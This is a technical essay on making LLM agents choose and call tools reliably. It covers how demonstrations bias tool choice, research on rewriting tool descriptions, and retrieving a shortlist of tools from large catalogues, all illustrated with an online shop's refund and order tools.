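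The nearest evidence comes from *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), which added usage examples to the description of one of two competing tools. GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool with examples in 47.3% of cases and the original in 41.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 46.7% and 29.3%. The preference could be partly sensible, because examples in a tool's own description may have made the tool easier to use. *BiasBusters* (2025) directly studied bias between equivalent tools, including a preference for tools listed earlier, but it varied the tools' documentation and the model's training, not the demonstrations.

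The shop can run the missing experiment on its own agent, using requests that clearly belong to one tool or the other. It would test them with three versions of the prompt: one with the four-to-one mix, one with the mix reversed, and one with the database demonstration moved to the end. If the agent's choice of tool changes between versions, the demonstrations are biasing it. The order of the tools in the candidate list should stay fixed, or vary in the same way for every version, so that it doesn't affect the comparison.

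### Why nobody can test every set

With 100 candidate demonstrations, a developer can form 75,287,520 different sets of five, or 9,034,502,400 if order counts. Testing each unordered set on 250 requests would take about 18.8 billion model calls, or almost 600 years at one call per second.

Testing a random sample of orders is a manageable way to find a good order for the demonstrations. On classification tasks, Li and colleagues found that the best of 16 to 32 random orders gave over 98% of the accuracy of the best of 128. Tasks with free-form answers needed 64 to 100 orders to reach 95%. About 250 test items were enough to choose between orders. These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because when orders differ by only a few points, an average order already achieves most of the best one's accuracy.

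A developer could try 20 sets in one order each and then try 16 orders of the best set. With 250 requests per test, this takes 9,000 calls. It would miss a set that does well only in an order that wasn't tried. The best score may also be partly due to chance. At 80% accuracy, a score on 250 requests has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is as large as the typical difference between orders. Using the same requests for every test reduces this noise, but the developer should still check the winner on fresh requests before trusting a small gain.

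Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, present a more efficient search method called CASE. It keeps a shortlist of promising sets and tests one at a time, using a linear model to estimate how good the untested sets are. They report up to 87% fewer model calls than other leading selection methods, with no loss of performance. But the result still depends on the test requests. If they contain no questions like the one about shipping on the last order, the search may still choose the biased set.

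### Coverage, similarity and contrast

One simple approach, coverage, is to include at least one demonstration for every tool or kind of request. Liu's results support this, since they suggest that a model may neglect an option that the demonstrations never show. The prompt is also fixed, so the developer can test it once. But coverage becomes impractical with hundreds of tools, and giving each tool one demonstration doesn't reflect that customers need some tools much more often than others. The documentation can describe rarely needed tools without a demonstration for each.

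Similarity retrieval fetches the stored demonstrations most similar to each new request, since those are the most likely to help. *DICE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) chooses relevant demonstrations again at every step of an agent's task, because an example that suits the first step may not suit the third.

Retrieving similar demonstrations can fail because similarly worded requests sometimes need different tools. "How much was shipping on my last order?" resembles the demonstrations about Norway and express shipping, but both of those use `search_help`, which is the wrong tool for this request. Retrieval could fill the prompt with such examples, producing the one-sided mix that did the most damage in Liu's tests. *Provoking Multi-modal Few-Shot LVLM via Exploration-Exploitation In-Context Learning* (2025) found cases like this among questions about images, where the most similar demonstrations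 misled the model and less similar ones corrected it. In tool use, *GenTool* (2025) gave GPT-series models demonstrations related to each test request, and nearly all of their scores fell. This shows that related examples can hurt, though it doesn't prove that these ones favoured the wrong tools.

Choosing diverse demonstrations avoids near-duplicates. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) distinguishes ranking, which scores each demonstration separately and takes the top few, from set selection, which chooses a group together. Ranking may select two demonstrations about shipping prices even though the second adds little. Diversity also breaks up accidental patterns. If one demonstrated database request includes an order number and another doesn't, the number no longer looks like a requirement. However, some demonstrations chosen for diversity will have little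 to do with the current request, and the model may still imitate them.

Contrasting demonstrations are more promising for tools that are easy to confuse. The shop could replace the demonstration about suede boots with "How much did I pay for shipping in May?", which needs `query_orders`, and put it next to "How much is express shipping?" The two requests have nearly the same wording but need different tools, so the pair shows the model what the choice depends on.

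*ARMOR* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version for chemistry. Its agent has several tools that predict whether a reaction is feasible, and the tools often disagree. For past reactions where they disagreed, ARMOR stores a tool that was right, the tools that were wrong, and a language model's explanation of why the first one suited the reaction better. When tools disagree on a new reaction, it retrieves similar cases as demonstrations. ARMOR outperformed both single tools and other ways of combining them, especially on reactions where the tools disagreed. It also has other components for ranking tools, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the contrast between right and wrong tools in the demonstrations.

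### Order and number

The easiest precaution when ordering demonstrations is to alternate between tools and avoid ending with several uses of the same one. For the shop, that means moving the database demonstration out of first place. This won't guarantee a good order, because no pattern has worked across models and tasks. Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how well an order worked on the largest GPT-3 model and how well it worked on a smaller version. In the 2025 study, an order that worked best on one set of maths problems did no better than average on another. A developer who tunes the order therefore has to repeat the work after changing the model.

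Alternatively, shuffling the demonstrations for every request stops one tool from always benefiting from the last position. But order still affects each individual request, and failures become harder to reproduce. Shuffling also doesn't correct an imbalance in the demonstrations, such as four for one tool and one for another.

Adjusting the model's output instead of the prompt has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A" to see which label the examples favoured, then rescaled the model's probabilities so that both labels came out equal for that input. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. But Lu and colleagues found that results still varied a lot with the order of the examples after the correction, and Liu found that the correction left a 40-point loss when all the examples had the same label. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities.

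Adding more demonstrations doesn't reliably remove bias either. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models on labeling text as safe or unsafe, with examples that alternated between the two labels. As the number of examples grew, the bias stayed in Qwen3.5, slowly shrank in Llama-3 and reversed in a third model.

In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the case for using very few demonstrations. They tested an OpenAI model on reasoning problems and found that using one random demonstration instead of the usual seven or eight lowered scores by at most 7 points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one well-chosen demonstration scored about 83%, against 60% for all eight. But they defined a good demonstration as one that led to the right answer, so the 83% depends on trying eight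 prompts for each problem and knowing which answer was correct, which an agent can't do with a live request.

They also report that adding good demonstrations lowered accuracy on easy problems, while adding bad ones raised it on hard problems, which they attribute to interference between demonstrations. At least part of this is a selection effect. The first good demonstration gives 100% accuracy by definition and the first bad one gives zero, so almost any change to the prompt would move the results in those directions. Their finding that extra demonstrations often add little is sounder. Hsieh and colleagues similarly found that, with tools, switching between sets of demonstrations changed the results about as much as adding demonstrations to the documentation.

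Long worked solutions can make reasoning models less accurate. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave such models demonstrations with full reasoning on hard maths and science questions. On the maths competition AIME 2025, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. On science questions, three demonstrations lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%. This fits OpenAI's warning about examples and reasoning models, though a short demonstration of a tool call is very different from pages of mathematics. A developer who adds a demonstration to fix one failure should still check that the agent hasn't become worse at handling other requests.

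### An agent's own calls as demonstrations

An agent also adds examples to its prompt as it works, because earlier requests and the calls that followed them stay there in the same form as demonstrations. After thirty questions about the help pages, the shop's agent has thirty more examples of `search_help`, all more recent than anything the developer wrote. Unlike most written demonstrations, these examples include results, so they can show the model that a tool has failed.

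*Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used a benchmark called TBMT to measure tool-selection bias over several turns. Earlier studies had measured it only on single requests. The paper found that earlier tool choices led agents to reuse the same tools, even after other exchanges with the user. Agents sometimes reused a tool that was wrong for the new request, although reuse can be reasonable when a tool has worked well. The researchers reduced the bias by altering a small fraction of the model's neurons, which a developer can't do with a closed model.

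So for the shop, a balanced set of demonstrations may not stay balanced for long, and a test made only of opening requests can miss the problem. Starting a new conversation for each unrelated task would remove the old calls, but also any useful context.

### Leaving a tool that has stopped working

An agent should drop its habit of using a tool when it sees that tool keep failing. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested whether this happens. The agent had three groups of five tools for finding meeting times. All 15 did the same job, but only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a bare failure message. The documentation didn't say which group was working or that this could change.

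Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then split each run into three versions that shared the same history. In one, B continued to work; in another, A worked again; and in the third, C worked for the first time. He split the runs again after turn 65 and ended them at turn 90. Each of the four models had 16 runs. These are the shares of turns on which the agent completed the task after the change at turn 40:

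| Model | B continues to work | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when they had to switch to a group that had never worked before. Avoiding C was understandable at first, because any earlier attempt to use it had failed. But once B was failing every time, the agent had good reason to try something else. In a separate check, Ye swapped which group played which role, and the differences depended on the groups' history in the run rather than their names.

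DeepSeek's model tended to commit early to one group, so runs that settled on the right group did very well and others kept missing it. gpt-5.5 called several groups on the same turn. When C became the working group, only a quarter of gpt-5.5's calls went to C, yet it completed 87% of the tasks. Calling several groups is a good safeguard when calls use few resources and do no harm, as they did here, but it is a poor approach for actions such as issuing refunds, where extra calls could do harm.

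Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that had succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. He scored each run by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the instruction, gpt-5.5 scored 0.86 instead of 0.14, and deepseek-v4-pro scored 0.74 instead of 0.38. The other two models improved far less, with mimo-v2.5 rising from 0.13 to 0.15 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite from 0.25 to 0.32. Much of the gain for gpt-5.5 came from dropping unnecessary calls, since it was already completing most tasks. The instruction also suits this test unusually well, because a failure always meant that the whole group was down. If a real service fails only occasionally, switching after every error could be worse than retrying.

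### Remembering the situation instead of the next tool

Some agents also store experience from earlier tasks. Tool graph memory, for example, records which tool followed which in successful runs and uses this to guide the next choice. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, compared two such systems with a memory of written insights, which describe what to do or avoid in a given kind of situation. They ran nine open models on two benchmarks, one with 207 scenarios and the other with 160 tasks, and repeated each run three times.

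| Memory | Significantly better than no memory (of 18 comparisons) | Significantly worse | Average change on the two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolNet (shows only tools that followed the last one) | 0 | 12 | −1.9 and −12.1 points |
| H-EPM (suggests two next tools) | 4 | 0 | +1.6 and +2.4 points |
| Written insights | 9 | 1 | +2.9 and +4.7 points |

H-EPM also needed 2.7 times as many model calls as an agent without memory on the first benchmark, while insights needed only 3% more. H-EPM's suggestions seem to contribute little to its gains. For one Mistral model, H-EPM raised the score from 0.545 to 0.603, but the score was still 0.602 with the suggestions removed. An instruction not to give up before trying the available tools did nearly as well, at 0.594.

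Even when the researchers always suggested the correct next tool, the Mistral model reached 0.682, and many scenarios still failed. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 4% of the failures they examined. The rest came from not calling a tool at all, calling it before a necessary earlier step, or passing the wrong arguments.

A record that one tool usually follows another leaves out the reason for the call. In the shop, such a record would mostly show `search_help` following `search_help`. A written insight could specify that questions about a customer's own purchases need the order database, even without an order number, which would help with the question about shipping. But the benefit may be limited to weaker models, since neither written insights nor tool graph memory raised the score by more than half a point on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1.

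## Writing documentation a model can act on

The shop could also put its insight about customers' own purchases in the description of `query_orders`, so the agent has it from the first request. Few published descriptions include advice like this, and some are wrong about what their tools do.

### One description, improved part by part

The shop also has a refund tool, with this documentation:

```json
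{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Creates a refund.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
      "reason": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The description only repeats the tool's name. "Refund" could mean paying money back, issuing store credit or opening a request for a colleague to approve, and an agent that guesses wrong will promise the customer something false. A better opening is "Pays a customer back for a paid order, in full or in part, to the original payment method." Even large companies publish descriptions as vague as the shop's. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PayPal's official invoice tool, whose whole description is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

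After stating the tool's purpose, the documentation should explain when to use it. A customer who writes "I don't want this any more" may need a refund, a cancellation or an exchange, and the shop has a tool for each. The developer can add: "Use when the customer has paid and should get money back. For an unpaid order use `cancel_order`, and to swap an item use `create_exchange`." This prevents the agent from choosing the refund tool just because the customer sounds unhappy. Naming the alternatives is more helpful than writing only "do not use for exchanges", which would leave the agent to search for the right tool.

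The parameters have a more expensive gap. Nothing in the schema gives the unit of `amount`, so a model asked to refund $25 will probably pass 25. If the payment system counts in cents, the customer gets 25 cents. The developer can rewrite the fields like this:

```json
"order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number without a prefix, e.g. '5521'"},
"amount_cents": {"type": "integer",
                 "description": "Amount in cents, e.g. 2500 for $25. Leave out to refund the whole order"},
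"reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong_item", "other"]}
```

The new name puts the unit into every call. The list of reasons stops the model from writing a sentence where the shop's records need a category, and the note about leaving out the amount means the model doesn't have to look up the order total.

Real tools fail because their descriptions lack similar details. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds the year a scientific work was published. An agent with a question about Newton's law of gravitation wrongly passed "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. When the description asked for the full title, the agent passed *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. Hasan and colleagues discuss a share-price tool whose description offers either a preset period or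 "start and end", but doesn't give the exact names of the date fields or their format. A model may then use the preset period and fetch several years of prices to answer a question about one month.

The documentation also needs to explain what a tool returns. For example, `create_refund` might return an ID and the status "pending". The agent could take this to mean that a manager must approve the refund, or that the call failed and it should try again. The developer can prevent both mistakes by writing "Returns a refund ID. 'Pending' means the refund has gone through and the bank will pay within five days."

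The description ends with side effects and limits: "Each call pays out again, so never repeat a call that returned a refund ID. The customer gets an email at once. Refunds cannot be reversed. Orders over 180 days old fail." These sentences help prevent double payments, a second confirmation email and promises of refunds on orders that are too old. They can't rule out a double payment, so the tool's code should also reject refunds that total more than the customer paid.

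Someone who knows the code can write most of this from memory, but some limits appear only when the tool runs. When Hasan and colleagues requested prices for a single day from the share-price tool, it returned nothing because it needs a range of dates.

### How good published descriptions are

Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers that earlier studies had used. They drew six components of a good tool description from Anthropic's guidance and other sources, and had three small language models score each tool's description on each component from 1 to 5. A component that averaged below 3 counted as a "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of a likely problem. Of the tools, 97.1% had at least one smell.

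Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *From Docs to Descriptions*, that compared tool descriptions with the tools' code instead of a scoring guide. They collected 10,831 servers in March 2025 and used gpt-4o-mini for the comparison. They sorted the problems the model found into 18 categories under four headings: accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness. The most common problem was a tool name that other tools also use, found in 7,894 servers (73%).

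| Part of the documentation | Hasan and colleagues: share of tools with a defect | Wang and colleagues: cases, as a share of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 56.0% | Confusing: 33% |
| When to use the tool | 89.3% | Missing: 27%; confusing: 15% |
| Parameters | 84.3% | Wrong meaning: 32%; no description: 12% |
| Return values | Part of the score for purpose | Missing: 29% |
| Side effects and limits | 89.8% (limits) | Side effects missing: 7%; unclear limits: 10% |
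| Length | 79.1% (too short or incomplete) | Irrelevant detail: 27% |
| Examples | 77.9% | No such category |

The two columns differ widely, partly because one study marked descriptions against an ideal and the other counted problems that a model flagged. The 97.1% is the less useful figure because a simple tool with a clear description can fall short for lack of examples alone, even though Hasan and colleagues later found that removing examples made no significant difference to success. The cutoff is also strict. Airbnb's search tool scored 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, and the average of 2.7 counts as a defect. The counts from Wang and colleagues depend on one older model, and the researchers don't report how often it was wrong. A repeated name also does no harm until an agent connects to two servers that use it.

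Wrong parameter meanings are probably the most damaging defect in the table. A model may guess a parameter's meaning correctly if the description is missing, but it will make the same error every time it follows a wrong description.

Hasan and colleagues found no significant difference in description quality between the 23 servers maintained by official organisations and the 80 community servers. With so few official servers, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but a well-known publisher clearly doesn't guarantee a good description.

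### What repair does to success and cost

Hasan and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini rewrite tool descriptions to see whether better ones help. They also ran each tool on at least one request that should work and one that should fail, and used the results to write examples and limits. They then tested agents on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas, including finance, maps and web search.

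| Model | Tasks completed, original descriptions | Tasks completed, repaired descriptions | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67%. Hasan and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which agents explore more but also complete more tasks.

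The evidence that repaired descriptions increase the number of steps is weaker than the evidence that they help models complete more tasks. For three of the models, the researchers tested only the repaired descriptions and took the original scores from the benchmark's earlier paper. They ran both versions only for Qwen3-Next, which completed 13 more tasks with the repaired descriptions, a statistically significant gain, and needed about a quarter fewer steps. The increase in steps could therefore partly come from differences between the two teams' set-ups. Qwen3-Next also received shorter descriptions than the other models, because the full text would have overloaded its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). These covered purpose, guidelines and limits but left out examples and parameter explanations. GLM-4.5's two scores don't cover the same tasks, since its run on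 code repositories failed.

The reported harm is also smaller than it sounds. Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and area (reported as 16.67%), but in three of them it fell by only one task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 went from completing 15 of 55 web-search tasks to completing 10, but the new run used a different search tool.

Hasan and colleagues also tried giving agents only some parts of the repaired text. On finance tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 57.5% of the time with the full text and 67.5% with only purpose and guidelines. One cause may be a sentence that no agent can act on, which the rewriting model had put among the limits of the share-price tool: "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". On map tasks, the full text did better, with 31% success compared with 20% for the two parts. These gaps are four and five tasks from single runs,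 so they don't show that finance tools need shorter descriptions than map tools.

Wang and colleagues measured which tool a model chose, not whether it completed the task. They rewrote the description of one of five tools that did the same job, and gpt-4o-mini chose that tool 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The rewrite helps the tool's owner, but it doesn't help the user if all five tools work equally well.

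### EASYTOOL and PLAY2PROMPT

An early automatic method, EASYTOOL, has a language model condense long documentation into short instructions in a standard form and add usage scenarios. It can remove clutter, but it doesn't run the tool, so it has no reliable way to discover a missing fact. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLAY2PROMPT*, add that step. Their method starts with the tool and its existing documentation and works as follows:

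1. A language model calls the tool with trial arguments, reads the result or error message, and tries again until it has some valid calls.
2. For each valid call, it writes a request that the call would serve, along with the answer. Starting from a working call means that every example has a known solution.
3. It scores the examples, favouring those that are clear and that the agent gets wrong with the original documentation. It revises the best ones over several rounds.
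4. A model rewrites the documentation after seeing the agent's errors on these examples. It keeps the versions that lead to the most correct answers and revises them again.
5. The agent receives the best documentation and some of the examples, which serve as demonstrations.

Fang and colleagues tested this on 310 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. Average accuracy rose from 85.9% to 92.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 92.4% to 94.9% for GPT-4o. They also removed each parameter description with a 50% chance. GPT-3.5 then scored 77.8%, and PLAY2PROMPT raised this to 87.3%, about the same as the model's 87.0% with the original documentation.

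A second benchmark, StableToolBench, has 790 requests that call real web services or simulations of them. These are the percentages of requests that the agent solved:

| Agent | Original documentation | EASYTOOL | PLAY2PROMPT, documentation only | PLAY2PROMPT, documentation and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 55.8 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 70B | 63.1 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 69.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

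The rewritten documentation alone did about as well as EASYTOOL. Examples alone gained 3.7 to 4.7 points, more than the new documentation did, so most of the advantage over EASYTOOL seems to come from the examples. Trying out the tool is still worthwhile because it supplies the working calls that the examples need. But it's only safe when calls are harmless, so the shop would have to use a test copy of its payment system to avoid paying out real refunds.

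### Training a model to rewrite descriptions

Guo and colleagues avoid running each new tool by training a model, Trace-Free+, to do the rewriting:

1. They collected 991 working tools from public web services and generated 2,189 requests, most of which needed several tools.
2. An agent attempted the requests, and they recorded where it succeeded and failed.
3. A language model improved each description in two passes, using general guidelines first and then rules drawn from the failures.
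4. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to turn the original documentation into the improved description. Early in training it usually also saw a summary of the agent's attempts, and later it usually didn't.
5. For a new tool, the trained model reads only the existing documentation and writes a new description.

The model is meant to learn what tool descriptions generally lack, such as the range of a value or a rule that two parameters must be used together, and to add this information to the descriptions of tools it has never seen. The researchers tested it on tools outside the training data, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The figures are percentages of requests in which the agent got every step right.

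| Requests | Original descriptions | General guidelines only | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, several tools | 33.5 | 41.5 | 44.6 |
| StableToolBench, one tool | 59.2 | 61.6 | 60.7 |
| Film database | 49.5 | 58.0 | 74.9 |
| Spotify | 34.9 | 45.7 | 49.3 |

After each step, the researchers ran the correct call even if the agent had chosen a different one. The scores therefore measure how well the agent understood each tool, and the agent might complete fewer requests on its own. EASYTOOL scored below the original descriptions on StableToolBench but above them on the film and Spotify requests. Guo and colleagues attribute EASYTOOL's poor results to prompts designed for older models.

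On StableToolBench, rewriting the descriptions once with general guidelines produced most of the gain, and it beat the trained rewriter on requests that needed one tool. A developer with a handful of tools can reasonably skip the training. Training had a clearer advantage on the film database, and Guo and colleagues recommend it for large collections of tools and tasks with several steps. Stronger agents gained less on another benchmark, where the new descriptions added at most about 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

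A rewriter that doesn't run the tool may also invent facts. Guo and colleagues give the example of a service that rates how walkable a place is. Its original description was "Get Walk Score", and the text for its `format` field came from an unrelated film service. The rewriter corrected this and added that latitude must lie between −90 and 90 and that the `bike` field accepts only the text "1". Latitude limits are common knowledge, but a model could make up a rule like the one for `bike`. Guo and colleagues present both additions as correct. They acknowledge that the rewriter may sometimes invent limits, but haven't measured how often. An invented limit is hard to spot because the agent stops making calls that would have worked. Someone should check every new constraint against the code or with a trial call.

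### When a model ignores correct documentation

Accurate documentation can still fail if training has biased the model toward a different tool. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias by giving a model the same request ten times without a tool list and letting it make up a tool call each time. If the model called `get_weather` eight times out of ten, its bias score for that request was 0.8. Across 300 requests, each of six models averaged between 0.61 and 0.78, so the models strongly favored particular tools even when none were listed.

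To study argument names, the researchers provided the tool's name but not its schema. They then measured how much each set of argument names overlapped with the most common set. The average overlap ranged from 0.57 to 0.71.

They next restored the documentation in two versions. When the list contained the tool the model expected, the model rarely chose wrongly, however strong its expectation. When they replaced that tool with an equivalent one that had a different name and description, errors rose steadily with the strength of the expectation (correlations of 0.58 to 0.72). Changing a tool's arguments had a similar effect on argument names (correlations of 0.50 to 0.64) but a weaker one on the values the model filled in.

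A separate test used about 1,000 requests and two fairly small models. The list always included a suitable tool with accurate documentation. These are the shares of requests on which the model called a wrong or non-existent tool:

| Change to the tool list | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| Equivalent tool under another name | 50.4% | 47.6% |
| Same tool, description reworded | 31.6% | 29.4% |
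| Unsuitable tools with similar names added | 38.0% | 36.0% |

Replacing the tool with an equivalent under another name more than doubled the errors. Rewording the description raised errors by 9 to 10 points even though the new text was still correct, so a developer can't assume that an accurate rewrite is harmless. In a real agent, a call to a nonexistent tool would return an error and the model could try again, which would reduce the effect. But a call to the wrong existing tool might run without an error.

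In the 2023 test with renamed cloud commands, documentation was enough to get the model to use `--port` instead of the familiar `-P`. Qi and colleagues show that this doesn't always work, and their results suggest that a tool that does what a well-known one does should have the same name and arguments where possible. If it behaves differently, a distinctive name is safer, and the description should open with the difference.

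The developer can run the same check on a single tool by removing the list and asking for a refund ten times. If the model keeps writing `amount=25`, it may do the same with the real schema. Strict mode would force the name `amount_cents`, but the model could still put 25 in it, so the sample value of 2500 for $25 is useful.

More training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Qi and colleagues tested five methods for reducing tool errors, some that retrain the model and others that adjust its internal activity. All five reduced errors on the original tool list, but average errors across six versions of the list were slightly higher than with no method. The researchers call this "hallucination escape". When their own method detects a conflict, it strengthens the model's attention to the current tool list, which lowered the average by 23.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals,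 so developers can't apply it to a closed model themselves.

### Completeness against length

Longer descriptions leave less of the context window for the user's request, the model's reasoning and the tools' results, as *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out. Adding 100 tokens to each of an agent's 50 tool descriptions adds 5,000 tokens to every request to the model, and a ten-step task sends them ten times. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) analysed 399 pieces of feedback about MCP and found reports of tools that failed because their descriptions were too long. Users also complained of prompts of about 11,700 tokens, 40% of which were MCP instructions.

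But a short description can use more compute overall if it leads to failed calls, so compute per completed task is a better measure than prompt length. In the tests by Hasan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 took 54% more steps per task with the repaired descriptions but completed more tasks, so its steps per completed task fell from about 29 to 27. For Qwen3-Coder the same figure rose from 39 to 54, so the repair made it much less efficient, if the older baseline is comparable.

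No fixed length suits every tool, and developers can't rely on the 600-word peak from 2023 for current models. They can check each sentence by asking whether the agent would act differently without it. The refund tool's warning about repeated calls easily passes this test, but a sentence about the payment system's history wouldn't, nor would one that repeats the schema's list of permitted reasons.

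### Testing a rewrite on new requests

A tool description rewritten to fix certain failures will usually fix them, so testing it on those same failures can't show whether it works in general. The shop should split its sample of real requests in two before it starts revising. It can study the agent's mistakes on one half and revise the text as often as it likes, then use the other half only to compare the final version with the original. Documentation from PLAY2PROMPT needs a separate test too, because PLAY2PROMPT chooses it by its score on examples that PLAY2PROMPT itself generated.

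The test requests should include some that belong to neighbouring tools and some that need no tool. A more attractive description of `create_refund` could lead the agent to call it for customers who want an exchange, and a test made up only of refund requests would not reveal this. For each request, the shop should record whether the agent chose the right tool, passed the right arguments and completed the task, and how many steps and tokens it used. The shop needs to test both versions of the description on the same model with the same other tools, a control that most of the comparisons by Hasan and colleagues lacked.

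Because both versions face the same requests, the comparison depends on the requests whose outcome changes. Suppose that, out of 200 requests, the new description fixes 14 that used to fail and breaks 4 that used to work. If the rewrite made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. If it instead fixes 40 and breaks 30, the net gain is still ten requests, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time. The shop should also read the 30 broken requests, because they may share a cause, such as one misleading sentence. It can then fix that cause and repeat the comparison on fresh requests.

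## Choosing which tools to put in front of the model

An application with a few tools can send all of their documentation with every request. An application with hundreds usually has to send a selection, and the model can't call a tool left out of that selection, however well it is documented.

### Why the model doesn't see every tool

Anthropic gives the example of an agent connected to five MCP servers. GitHub's 35 tools take up about 26,000 tokens and Slack's 11 take about 21,000. Three monitoring services bring the total to 58 tools and about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. Jira, a task tracker, would add another 17,000.

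Many current models can hold a list of that size, but some catalogues are far larger. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, describe the catalogue of their company, Arcade, which runs tool calls for business agents. The definitions of the catalogue's 8,252 tools total about 1.76 million tokens, more than any model they tested can take in at once.

Long lists also make it harder for the model to choose the right tool. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. An agent that confuses those two could send a private message to a whole channel. In *HumanMCP* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right tool for about 98% of requests when they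 saw 10 tools and about 88% when they saw 100. These are small, older models, so current ones may lose less accuracy.

### How a search can hide the right tool

The usual solution is tool retrieval. A search program ranks the tools by comparing their documentation with the request, then passes the model a shortlist to choose from. The program can compare words, as Hsieh and colleagues did with their cloud commands. BM25, a standard formula for this, raises a tool's score for each word its documentation shares with the request, and rarer words count more. The program can instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings can match "parcel" with "package", which a word search would miss.

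Suppose the online shop now has 200 tools, and a customer writes, "My parcel is marked as delivered but it never came." A simple search counts shared words, ignoring common ones such as "my" and "is":

| Rank | Tool | Description | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `track_parcel` | Shows whether a parcel is on its way or delivered | 2 |
| 2 | `send_delivery_alert` | Texts the customer when a parcel is delivered | 2 |
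| 3 | `redirect_parcel` | Changes the address where a parcel will be delivered | 2 |
| 4 | `find_locker` | Lists lockers where a parcel can be delivered | 2 |
| 5 | `get_delivery_photo` | Shows the courier's photo of a delivered parcel | 2 |
| 6 | `open_claim` | Opens a claim with the courier for a lost parcel | 1 |

A customer says a parcel never arrived. The model needs `open_claim`, but that tool is not on its shortlist of five. It will probably call `track_parcel` instead and reply that the parcel has arrived. A more capable model couldn't call `open_claim` either, because it would have the same five tools.

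A shortlist of six would include the right tool for this request, but the right tool for the next one might rank tenth. Embeddings might do better than word matching, because "never came" is close in meaning to "lost". The shop can also rewrite the tool's description as "Opens a claim with the courier for a parcel that is lost, or marked as delivered but never came." The new description shares five words with the request, which is enough to rank the tool first.

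Anthropic recommends writing tool names and descriptions that help the search find the right tool. Its good example is `search_customer_orders`, with a description that lists what the tool can search by and what it returns. Its bad example is `query_db_orders`, described only as "Execute order query". The name of the shop's tool, `query_orders`, is much closer to the bad example.

### Letting the model do the searching

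In the example above, the application searches once, using the customer's words. With the tool search that Anthropic released in November 2025, the model writes the searches itself and can search again later. The developer still sends every definition to Anthropic's API but marks most of them as deferred, which keeps them out of the prompt. The prompt initially contains only the search tool and a few tools the developer keeps loaded. When the model searches, the API adds the full definitions of the matching tools, typically three to five. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cuts the model's context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, including the definitions the search adds.

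In Anthropic's internal tests, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%, cutting each model's errors by between 40% and 50%. Anthropic doesn't describe the test requests or give the number of tools. Newer models have also replaced both models tested.

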